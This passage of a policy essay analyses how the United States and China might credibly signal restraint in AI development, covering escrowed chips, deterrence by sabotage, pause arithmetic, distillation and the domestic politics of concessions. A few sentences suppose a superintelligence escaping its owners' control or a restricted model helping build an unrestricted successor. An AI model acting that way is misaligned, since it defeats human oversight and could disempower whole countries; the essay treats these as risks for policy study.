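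Congress could also demand a say before the president attacked another country. The Constitution requires Congress's approval for war, but presidents have repeatedly used limited force without asking first. In 2011, the government argued that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities", so the usual 60-day limit on unapproved operations did not apply.

A reform would need careful wording to cover an AI-enabled first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. A bill introduced in 2014 would have covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. An AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and end within hours.

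Covert action, in which the government hides its role, leaves a larger gap. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may limit notice to eight congressional leaders. A president who gives no advance notice must inform the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion", but the law sets no deadline. Patell and Guest suggest adding one.

They also suggest appointing officials with a record of caring about sovereignty and holding regular talks with the rival. The United States could easily hold talks whatever its intentions, but repeated contact would give the rival a chance to notice if American aims were changing.

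These reforms would let more Americans object to a first strike, but Congress might want dominance as much as the president did. The reforms might also fail just when a rival needed them. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a superintelligence able to dominate other countries would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home, probably more than democratic checks could contain. A president with that power might no longer have to listen to Congress.

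### Chips held abroad and weapons that cannot strike first

Stronger measures would make domination impossible, or ruinous for the state that attempted it. Patell and Guest describe three, all of them speculative, and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

In an escrow arrangement, the United States would hand something valuable to a third party and lose it if it broke its promise. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many AI chips in a country over which Washington has little control. Americans could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. The chips would stay there indefinitely, because a greedy government could wait for a fixed return date and then attack.

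The main difficulty is again the size of the penalty. The chips would have to be worth more to the United States than domination, and it would hesitate to put that much in foreign hands. A dominant United States might take the chips back by force. The host could destroy them first, but only if it noticed the attack in time. The United States could also build replacements at home before breaking its promise, so its rival would have to watch American data centres too.

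In 1987, the engineer Eric Drexler discussed active shields, which are weapons with built-in limits on attack. One version would fire only after detecting enemy aggression. But its owner might fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep it locked.

In a simpler version, a missile would disable itself on entering the rival's airspace, so it would only need to track its location. But such a missile could not retaliate against the rival's territory either. To keep its deterrent, the United States would need other missiles without this limit, and it could use those to strike first.

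The main weakness of active shields is that they reassure a rival only if they make up most of the arsenal. The rival must also be confident that nobody can remove the shields' limits and that nobody is secretly building ordinary weapons. Cold War permissive action links are only a partial precedent, because they stop an individual from firing a weapon but not the government that holds the codes.

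The third device, automatic degradation, would lock or destroy important American assets after an American first strike, for example by cutting the power to military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked similarly. If a party formally complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

A false alarm could be disastrous. A rival might forge evidence of an American strike to disable the United States just before launching its own attack. An override would reduce this danger, but a greedy American government could use it after actually striking first. Such a government could also build new systems that the mechanism did not cover.

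A guarantee that American AI models would be unable or unwilling to help with domination would have similar problems. A rival would have to check every powerful model and rule out hidden ones. Even a model that passed the check might help build a successor with no such restriction, or invent something that people could turn into a weapon without its help.

### How much reassurance does a rival need?

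The rival in the game is certain that the United States will gain a decisive lead. Patell and Guest think real governments would be much less sure, and therefore that partial reassurance could be enough.

Suppose a rival sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can give any state a decisive lead and, if it can, an 80 per cent chance that the United States will be that state. The chance of a decisive American lead is then 40 per cent. If the rival also thinks the United States would be 60 per cent likely to abuse that lead, the overall risk of abuse is 24 per cent, just above the 20 per cent at which the rival would go to war. American restraint measures would only have to lower the 60 per cent to below 50. If the rival were certain that the United States would gain a decisive lead, they would have to lower it to below 20.

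The promise might not have to last for ever either. A rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does.

There are good reasons to doubt that any state could gain a decisive lead over a nuclear power. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon points out that an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile missiles, bombers and hidden weapons almost simultaneously, through thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test in advance. Even a perfect missile defence would not be enough, because the victim could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory. Fearon concludes that even a state with far greater wealth and better conventional weapons could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He allows one exception, AI that could control people's minds, which he considers fanciful.

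CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* also relies on nuclear deterrence in arguing that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to the United States. A government that accepted this argument would have less reason to seek dominance. CSIS uses "restraint" differently from Patell and Guest, to mean fewer military commitments abroad and more attention to the economy. But it also wants the United States to strive for global leadership in AI, with lighter regulation to help its companies grow, which might still alarm Beijing.

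Fearon's reasoning can calm a rival only if the rival's leaders believe it. But Chinese leaders may not be close to war anyway. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, suggests that they might be content to let the Americans develop the technology first and then make better use of it themselves. They might also doubt that Washington could control AI that a private company had built.

According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, influential people in China appear more likely than those in the United States to be sceptical about the potential of large language models. IAPS also expects China to watch American progress closely, so this scepticism could fade if the models keep improving. Washington therefore has some reason to offer reassurance early, while a modest promise might still be enough. However, raising the subject early could itself suggest that a decisive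 lead is near.

A promise about how a state will use its AI would also not reduce the danger of losing control of it. IAPS notes that a superintelligence that escaped American control could disempower China as well.

### Resilience or the threat of sabotage

A rival is also less likely to attack if it expects the attack to fail. In the example, war always stops the American project, so the rival goes to war when the risk of domination is above 20 per cent. If war stopped the project only half the time, the rival would go to war only when the risk was above 40 per cent.

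Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend this kind of protection in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. A protected industry deters attack even if the rival disbelieves every American promise, but protection doesn't make those promises more believable.

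In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise of peaceful use. Hendrycks and Khoja want each power to deter the others by threatening to sabotage any project that seems likely to produce a superintelligence. The clearest trigger would be a project in which AI carried out AI research without human involvement. They see heavy protection of data centres against sabotage as a danger, and argue that a state that protected its data centres this way and refused to negotiate would be confirming its hostile intentions.

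Their approach avoids the power shift problem, because the rival acts before anyone becomes dominant. But Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja do not consider whether a state could build trust by showing restraint. Threats also depend on promises, because a state has little reason to stop at the line its rival has drawn unless it believes the rival will then leave its AI projects alone.

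The threat may not be believable either. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that neither would have an obvious moment to attack, so each would watch the other in near-paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja respond to such doubts by arguing that data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, and that most AI companies have lax security.

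Mazarr proposes almost the opposite policy, in which both countries would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They could then add transparency, visible restraint in using new AI capabilities, and protection against attack. He accepts that they trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

The disagreement depends largely on how quickly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so there would be no single moment when one state could impose its will. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated AI research could put one state far ahead within months or years. Gradual progress would give each side time to see whether the other is keeping its promises, but a state that waits for such evidence during a sudden advance may respond too late.

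### A promise not to build superintelligence

Katzke and Futerman argue that states should agree not to build superintelligence at all. They start from the assumptions behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They argue that a race under those assumptions would defeat its own purpose. Rivals would have reason to attack before the project succeeded. If it did succeed, the winner might lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat the world's strongest armies. Even if the winner kept control, the concentration of power could end the democracy the project was meant to protect.

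They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma" with the same structure as the Stag Hunt, and they propose an international agreement with verification to solve it.

Such an agreement would largely avoid the power shift problem. A state that broke it would still be vulnerable while it built superintelligence, so the others could punish it if they noticed in time. The type shift problem would also be milder, because a new and greedier government would not inherit a decisive lead. But every state would give up whatever benefits superintelligence might bring, whereas the United States could keep them under Patell and Guest's promise.

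The agreement would then depend on whether states could detect a secret project. Katzke and Futerman expect that they could, because they think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and stand apart from the rest of the economy. This is doubtful, because Vaynman and Volpe's objection to AI inspections applies here too, and several American companies openly aim to build models that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. If superintelligence came from improving those commercial models, there would be no separate project for inspectors to find. The agreement would have to limit the commercial models themselves, which would make it harder to negotiate and verify.

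## Who can better afford to hold back, the leader or the follower?

The leader can usually hold back with less risk, because it can lose some ground and still be ahead. Its restraint also does more to slow the frontier. But a leader that asks everyone to slow down together is asking the follower to stay behind, and Chinese state media have read American calls for a slowdown this way.

### How far ahead is the United States?

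Recent estimates put the best American models about four to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gave a range of four to eight months in August 2026. In November, Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American companies led by six to nine months. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

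Test scores are less consistent. On 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Two months later, Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that no Chinese model remained in the top ten of an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, 18 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been 4 points.

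Part of that change comes from a revision of the index, which now gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex agentic tasks. Chinese models do worse on both. But the latest increase in the gap is due to new American models. In little more than a month, the top American score rose by 7 points and the top Chinese score by 1.

The gap in computing power is larger. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks the growth of AI, studied Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). They used satellite images to identify the cooling equipment on each building, estimated how much electricity the buildings could use, and worked out from Huawei's sales which chips probably filled them. They concluded that Horinger has as much computing power as 81,000 of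 Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Huawei is also unlikely to close the national gap soon, because it will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia, according to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

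Comparing two sites exaggerates the gap between the two countries. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in AI compute at nine to one, and Wang puts it at about seven to one. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews (2026), a Russian trade site, relays a South China Morning Post report that foreign cloud services give China the equivalent of 1 million H100s this year and will give it 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If so, China already rents about 12 times as much computing power as Horinger contains. Washington could try to cut off this access, but American export law covers chip sales and not remote use, as Anthropic's *2028* (2026) points out.

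### What would a pause cost the leader?

Suppose the United States is 8 months ahead and pauses for 3 months. If China keeps its usual pace, it makes up 3 months and the American lead falls to 5 months. If China's pace halves because its companies have fewer new American models to learn from, it makes up only 1.5 months and the lead falls to 6.5 months.

| China's pace during the American pause | Lead left after 3 months | Lead left after 6 months | Pause that would use up the whole lead |
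|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5 months | 2 months | 8 months |
| Two-thirds of normal | 6 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| Half of normal | 6.5 months | 5 months | 16 months |
| One-third of normal | 7 months | 6 months | 24 months |

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. This implies that China would advance at two-thirds of its normal pace if the US lead is 8 months, or one-third if it is 4 months. The group therefore thinks Washington could start slowing down on its own and speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. China might also choose to slow down. But the group expects a US-only slowdown to gain a year or so at most, whereas an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades.

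A pause could help protect the lead. The AI Futures Project argues that American companies are far from being able to keep out a foreign state's spies, so if they race to superhuman AI, China might obtain it almost immediately. If the United States had an 8-month lead and a 50 per cent chance of losing all of it to theft, for example, it would keep 4 months on average. If it spent 3 months improving its security, and this cut the chance of theft to 10 per cent, it would have a 5-month lead and keep 4.5 months on average.

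Parrack thinks the real American advantage should be measured in chips rather than months of lead. On this view, as AI takes over more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, so the United States could recover quickly from a pause. Parrack also considers ways this could fail, such as China pooling its computing power when the United States cannot. For example, if the United States had nine times China's computing power but split it equally among four companies, each company would have only 2.25 times as much as a single pooled Chinese project.

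### Does China's progress depend on American models?

The case for the US pausing alone is much stronger if a pause also slows China. It might, because Chinese companies can learn from American models through distillation (training one model on another's answers) and can adopt algorithms that American researchers discover.

Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its models and its competitors' models. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but it also cites Chinese sources. An article in a state-owned outlet called distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, the "back door" on which Chinese laboratories depend. A former ByteDance researcher described it as a shortcut that spares companies from building their own supply of training data.

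These sources show that distillation happens, but not how much Chinese progress would remain without it. MTS Live's *America First*, an essay arguing that American pacing might slow everyone, admits that its evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets". It also notes that Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques that American ones now use. The essay suggests measuring the share of each foreign model's abilities that comes from public American models, which nobody has yet done.

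In 2026, American companies and officials tried to stop distillation, and by the end of the year Chinese models had fallen further behind. This is what one would expect if Chinese companies depended on American models. But Chinese companies were also short of chips, and their American competitors were releasing new models unusually quickly, so the gap might have grown without the crackdown. The evidence supports some dependence, but it is too weak to show whether China's pace during a pause would fall by half or by a tenth.

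Any slowdown in China would probably also come late. A follower that is 8 months behind when the leader stops still has 8 months of American progress to learn from. China might therefore continue at close to its usual pace during a 3-month pause, and the leader would lose closer to 3 months of its lead than 1.5. A longer pause would slow China more, because Chinese companies would eventually run out of better models to copy.

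What the leader pauses also matters. MTS Live observes that American companies could slow the release of new abilities while slowing their internal work much less, which might preserve their lead. The United States would give up little by doing this, but delaying releases would not reassure China.

### Why a lead may be hard to regain

The calculations above assume that both countries return to their normal pace after the pause, which might not happen if AI begins to speed up its own development. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude has risen from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent. Suppose a pause lets China get 2 months ahead and automate its research first, so that it then advances twice as fast as the United States. Six months later it would be 8 months ahead.

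The chip gap Parrack describes makes this outcome less likely, because a country with a ninth of the computing power would struggle to advance twice as fast. That also makes it important for the leader to keep its chip advantage during a pause. If it paused and also loosened export controls, it would give up both its lead and its advantage in chips.

A government could also pause for too long because it had misjudged its lead. If the lead were really 4 months and China's pace did not change, a 6-month pause would leave the United States 2 months behind. A cautious government would therefore base the length of a pause on the lowest credible estimate of its lead, and would need good intelligence on unreleased Chinese models. Public rankings can't provide this, because they cover only models that companies let others test.

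### How the call to slow down looks from China

In September 2026, after Amodei called on companies to slow down, the state-run Global Times published *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), which quoted Chinese experts who thought both sides of the American debate wanted to preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said American companies had become nervous as Chinese models improved. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," Ma said. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the warnings about runaway AI an excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage.

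Global Times has reasons to make American motives look as bad as possible, so these quotations are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe. But American sources give the suspicion some support. Qi noted that in the same essay, Amodei had asked for stricter controls on chip exports to China. Four months earlier, Anthropic had written that the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". It argued that safety talks with China were most likely to succeed when the American advantage was large. A Chinese official who read both documents could reasonably conclude that the company wanted a slowdown that left China further behind.

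A call for everyone to slow down also does little to reassure rivals, since a greedy leader could make the same call. Ma predicted that no company would slow down, and Anthropic's small delays since then only partly contradict this.

Other Chinese scholars have taken the proposal more seriously. In June, five researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai examined an earlier Anthropic report that had called for laboratories in several countries to slow or pause together. Their paper, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), describes the safety argument at length and accepts that AI could improve faster than governments can respond. The researchers were still suspicious, because Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public three days before it released the report and was working with American intelligence agencies. But they put as much weight on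 practical problems, above all that outsiders cannot easily see whether a laboratory has stopped training. Unlike a company's motives, verification is a problem that two governments could address together through negotiation.

The Fudan researchers did not endorse a pause and doubted that any state would willingly restrict itself. Xiao, the Tsinghua researcher who described the early signs of a spiral, is more hopeful about limited safety cooperation. The Chinese scientists who helped write the Singapore research agendas treat loss of control as a shared problem. None of them has argued publicly that China should slow down first.

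Chinese officials have also varied in tone. In September a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded to the slowdown debate by criticising "fear-mongering". On 8 December another spokesperson, Mao Ning, said governments should promptly improve measures to stop AI getting out of control, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). Mao called for a global framework based on broad consensus but did not say China would join a pause.

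### What can a follower show by holding back?

If China paused for 3 months while the United States carried on, China's lag would grow from 8 months to 11. The pause would lower the risk of accidents with China's own models but otherwise make the world little safer.

The pause might also look like weakness. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that China is security-seeking, and that a security-seeking China would certainly pause while a greedy one would choose to pause half the time. A pause should then raise the official's estimate to 57 per cent. But if the official also thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a shortage of chips would have forced China to pause anyway, a greedy China would pause 85 per cent of the time, and the estimate should rise only to 44 per cent. Eisenhower's officials reasoned similarly when they saw that Khrushchev could cut his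 army because he had missiles.

A follower can give up things it has plenty of. China, for example, could accept limits on military uses that its current models make possible. Anthropic says that the Chinese army has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. By banning a specific use like this, China would give up something useful to an aggressor now, even if it never reached the frontier. American observers would need some way to verify the ban.

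Beijing could also act against distillation. If it shut down the networks of fraudulent accounts, American companies could see the result in their own records, and China would lose some of its ability to catch up. A greedy follower that depended on copying would be reluctant to do this. However, Beijing would have to admit, at least implicitly, that the copying had taken place.

Openness is less clear evidence of peaceful aims. Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their best models, which lets foreigners study them. But a company that is behind can win customers by giving its models away, whatever its government intends. The Chinese government would reveal more about its aims if it opened its large data centres to inspectors.

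### When the balance of power is changing

The players in Yoder and Haynes's experiment were equally strong and stayed that way. Restraint is harder to interpret when one state is catching up with another. Yoder's 2019 article *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism* models relations between a rising state and a declining one. A rising state has reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever its aims, because aggression would provoke its rival too early.

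Suppose a greedy follower could gain 3 by exploiting its rival now, or 10 by waiting until it was stronger. It would wait if it thought it had more than a 30 per cent chance of becoming stronger. Until then it would act just like a security-seeking state, so its rival would learn little from its good behaviour.

Yoder argued that the declining state can learn more by pulling back and giving the rising state an opportunity to expand, because restraint is more convincing when the rising state has that opportunity. In AI, the United States might allow limited chip sales to a civilian data centre in China that inspectors could visit, and see whether China kept to the terms. But a patient greedy state would also keep to them if the opportunity was small, and a larger test would risk more of the American lead.

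It is also unclear which country is rising. If the American lead is growing, as the December rankings suggest, the United States can expect to be much stronger later. Chinese officials would then have the same reason to discount American restraint, which is the power shift problem Patell and Guest described.

### Would China accept second place?

In a 6 December post reported by AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China* (2026), Amodei wrote that the American industry should not pause unless China did too. He thought a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety. He called the chance of China joining "very low" but wrote that "we should try".

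A joint pause suits the leader because it preserves the lead. If both countries stop for a year, an 8-month gap is still 8 months at the end. For the same reason, it may not suit China. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development, and to drop that threat in exchange for a deal in which both sides pace. The obvious means of throttling would be tighter limits on chips, chipmaking equipment and rented computing power.

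As an invented example, suppose Beijing values catching up at 10 and thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of doing so if the race continues. It also expects accidents from the race to do it 1 unit of harm. Racing is then worth 2 − 1, or 1. A joint pause that freezes China in second place is worth 0, so Beijing refuses. If throttling cut its chance of catching up to 5 per cent, racing would be worth 0.5 − 1, or −0.5, and Beijing would accept the pause.

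This could produce a deal but would not reassure anyone. A greedy Chinese government and a security-seeking one would both accept it, so Washington would not learn which it faced. Beijing would see a rival using its strength to keep China behind, which is how it would expect a greedy United States to behave. Beijing might respond by spending more on its own chips or by restricting exports that American companies need.

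The threat also works only if Washington would lift the restrictions in return for a pause, and Amodei wants to keep them. In the December post, he described a slowdown he considered more realistic than a joint pause, in which democracies introduce controls that constrain China while China limits its own AI because the technology threatens the Communist Party's rule. If the restrictions will stay whatever China does, they give Beijing no reason to agree to a pause.

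Better terms could also change China's answer. In the example, China would accept a joint pause without any threat if the deal came with something worth more than 1 to it, such as access to more chips for inspected civilian use. The United States could instead offer part of its lead by pausing first for 3 months and inviting China to join a longer pause afterwards. If China kept going during those months, the joint pause would begin with a gap of 5 to 6.5 months instead of 8. China would still be second, but it would have seen the United States give up part of a lead that a country intent on dominance would want to keep. If China refused to join, the United States could resume with most of its lead, provided it had not misjudged the lead's size.

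## What would AI concessions cost a leader at home?

An American president who slowed AI development while China carried on would probably suffer serious political damage, because opponents could say the president had let China win. A step that China matched would do less damage, and a president known for toughness could take it more safely than one known for caution. The political damage to a Chinese leader is much harder to judge.

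### Who can afford an olive branch?

Political scientists call leaders who favour military strength "hawks" and those who favour diplomacy "doves". According to an old saying, only Nixon could go to China. President Richard Nixon had built his career on opposing Communism, so when he visited Beijing in 1972, few Americans could accuse him of being soft on it.

Schultz (2005) studied the idea with a formal model in *The Politics of Risking Peace*. As in Kydd's game, two states that do not know each other's preferences have two periods in which to learn whether they can cooperate. Schultz added domestic politics, so a leader must also consider the reaction at home.

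Voters usually know less than their leader about whether a concession is wise, so they judge it partly by who proposes it. Suppose they see a 50 per cent chance that a concession to China is wise. A dove would propose it 90 per cent of the time if it were wise and 60 per cent if it were not. For a hawk, the figures are 40 per cent and 5 per cent. By Bayes' rule, voters become 60 per cent sure that the concession is wise if a dove proposes it, and 89 per cent sure if a hawk does. A hawk can therefore win voters' support for a concession more easily, but would pass up 60 per cent of wise concessions, compared with 10 per cent for a dove.

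In a series of survey experiments, Mattes and Weeks (*Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, 2019) found that hawks are better placed at home than doves to begin a reconciliation with an enemy. A hawk who makes peace seems moderate, and voters take the unexpected choice as a sign that the policy is sound.

The political cost of concessions also depends on the office a politician holds. Robert Trager, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, found that party elites in Congress gain by behaving as people expect of their party, and presidents gain by doing the opposite. A Republican president may therefore gain by being conciliatory towards China while Republicans in Congress gain by attacking the same policy.

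### Why a hawk's offer may fail abroad

A reputation that helps a leader at home can hurt abroad, where people may see a hawk's friendly gesture as a trick. In 2021 researchers tested this in two survey experiments with 4,575 American adults in total. Participants read about a future Russian leader who closed military bases in the Arctic, and then decided whether the United States should close some of its own. Half read that he was known for preferring military solutions, and half that he was known for preferring diplomacy.

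In the scenario where the United States started with the stronger Arctic force and Russia closed one base, about 30 per cent of participants wanted to reciprocate if the Russian leader was a hawk, compared with 46 per cent if he was a dove. Participants were also 31 percentage points more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace than that the hawk did. A larger gesture did not significantly reduce the hawk's disadvantage.

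If these percentages were the odds that a foreign government would reciprocate, a hawk would have the same overall chance of success as a dove only if the hawk were about one and a half times as likely to win support at home. If a dove had a 40 per cent chance of winning that support, a hawk would need 61 per cent. But the participants were all American, so the result is only indirect evidence of how Chinese officials would judge a hawkish American president.

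### When opposition makes a concession convincing

Opposition at home can make a concession more credible abroad, because the rival sees the leader accept a political loss to make it. As with other sacrifices, this works only if a greedy leader would be less willing to accept the loss. In the earlier example, winning trust was worth 5 to a security-seeking sender and 8 to a greedy one, and the step cost them 3 and 9, so only the security-seeking sender would take it. Slowing down could have those political costs if a greedy president depended on supporters who want dominance. But if the greedy president could privately tell those supporters that the slowdown was a trick, that president's cost might fall from 9 to 4, and both kinds of president would take the step.

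Stronger opposition can also prevent the concession. If the security-seeking president's cost rose from 3 to 6, neither president would act. A leader who does act may not survive long enough to complete the concession, as Sadat's assassination and the coup attempt against Gorbachev showed. The next president could reverse any step that did not go through Congress, and a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

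Beijing might therefore see a revolt in Congress both as evidence that the president was sincere and as a reason to doubt that the policy would last. It might also see an opportunity. The usual view is that a divided United States emboldens its rivals, but Myrick and Wang's *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry* points out that this view rests on untested assumptions.

### How Washington answered the call to slow down

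Republican leaders objected to Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown mainly because of China. The day after he published it, House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium because "China will overlap us", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). But he also said he would recall the House to vote on AI rules "if we had a solution", according to Phifer's *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (2026). House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries supported slowing down.

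President Trump said the same day that "whoever wins AI, wins", though he allowed that the country could have guardrails. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), a day later he called fears of AI a hoax, wrote that the only guardrail it needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and argued that a slowdown would waste the American lead over China.

A few days before Amodei's essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). When he testified to a House committee on 15 September, members of both parties raised worries about AI (Williams, *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing*, 2026). The next day he told Curi and Caputo that Washington was "open to discussions on avoiding shared risks" with China (*Scoop*, 2026).

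Ten days after his "hoax" posts, Trump received Xi in Washington for the visit that produced the AI dialogue and the incident channel. Bessent continued to combine tough language with modest cooperation. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October he criticised alarmism about AI and said the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China.

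This is roughly what the theory of the hawk's advantage predicts. Critics could not easily accuse Trump of giving in to people who feared AI, because he had just mocked them. But the steps he took were small, so they do not show that he could have taken a large one without serious political damage. The reactions also show that the damage depends on the kind of step. Republican leaders attacked the idea of slowing down while China advanced, but the administration was willing to talk to China about risks that both countries faced.

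### What the chip sales cost in Congress

The dispute over selling advanced chips to China gives a rough idea of the opposition a leader would face at home over a larger concession. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with the American government taking 25 per cent of the proceeds. The next month the Republican-led House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill, with overwhelming support from both parties, that would let Congress block such sales. Trump's own party was therefore ready to limit his power over a policy he had chosen.

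The opposition had limits. Nvidia had lobbied against a proposal to make chipmakers serve American customers first, and in December 2025 Congress left it out of the annual defence bill. A president with a powerful industry on his side can survive a lot of criticism. But Nvidia was lobbying for sales, and few companies would lobby for a cap on their own computing power.

The administration defended the chip sales as a source of revenue and a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, not as reassurance. If it had called them a gesture of goodwill, it could not have used those arguments and would probably have faced more resistance. But selling chips strengthens China directly. A short American slowdown would strengthen China less, so the chip dispute may exaggerate the opposition a slowdown would face at home.

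### Voters want caution, but would they accept a concession?

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64 per cent of American adults held this view, including majorities of both parties, and that only 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. A month later Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favouring safety did well. A president who regulated AI would therefore have some support.

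A voter can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose the United States slowing down alone. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member who criticises the spread of data centres, wants guardrails "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race", according to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). A good test would be a poll that asked whether the United States should slow down even if China did not, but the AP-NORC question was about the pace of AI in general.

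The Arctic experiments are a useful substitute, because they asked Americans to give up something specific to a rival. The table shows average support for closing American bases:

| | Russia closes one base | Russia closes most of its bases |
|---|---|---|
| The United States starts with the stronger force | 37% | 45% |
| Russia starts with the stronger force | 18% | 44% |

Average support never reached half, even though Russia had moved first. Fewer than one in five participants wanted to reciprocate when Russia would still have been stronger after closing a base. The first row is the closer comparison because the United States leads in AI, but voters would have to support a unilateral slowdown before the rival had done anything.

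Leaders also risk looking weak. CNN polls since 2003 have generally found Americans closely divided between hawks and doves, according to YouGov. Yet Friedman (2022) found that hawkish candidates have an electoral advantage even after accounting for how closely their positions match voters' own. They have this advantage because voters associate hawkishness with strong leadership. A president could therefore adopt a cautious AI policy that most voters prefer and still lose support by appearing weak towards China.

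### What would it cost a Chinese leader?

Xi Jinping does not face a competitive election, so any political harm from a concession would come mainly from party leaders, the army, nationalist opinion and companies. The evidence on all four is thin, especially on party leaders and the army, whose debates are secret. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, one of the country's most senior generals. If Xi can remove such a general, he can perhaps overrule the army on AI. But he may be removing generals because he doubts their loyalty, in which case a concession that angered the army could be dangerous for him.

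Nationalist opinion is easier to observe, though the Chinese government partly controls it. The government allowed angry protests at the American embassy in 1999, after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but prevented protests in 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter. Its control has limits, however. In surveys during the trade war with the United States, Chinese respondents considered imagined outcomes, and their approval of the government depended on whether it seemed resolute and on the economic consequences.

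State media may have made a slowdown politically harder for Xi to accept by presenting it as an American attempt to stay ahead. If he later accepted one, he would have to explain why it was no longer a trick, although state media would help him make that case.

Chinese companies would have mixed interests. A cap on computing power would hurt AI developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Looser American chip controls would help those developers but give Huawei's chips more competition. It is unclear how much influence any of these companies would have over a decision the Communist Party considered a matter of national security.

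Secrecy in Chinese politics weakens China's signals. Beijing can see when Congress attacks a president's policy. But if Xi overruled angry generals to accept inspections, Washington might never learn about the argument and could underestimate how much the concession had hurt him politically.

### How leaders lower the price

A leader can avoid some opposition by making a concession in private. To help end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey but insisted that Moscow keep the promise secret. Secrecy spared him a public argument with Congress and NATO allies. The promise still had value to Khrushchev because he could see whether the missiles left and could have embarrassed Kennedy by revealing the promise.

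A private promise about AI would often be weaker than a private promise to remove a weapon. If a president secretly promised not to attack China's nuclear command system with AI, Beijing would have no removal to observe. American voters could punish the president for breaking the promise only if Beijing revealed it and they believed Beijing.

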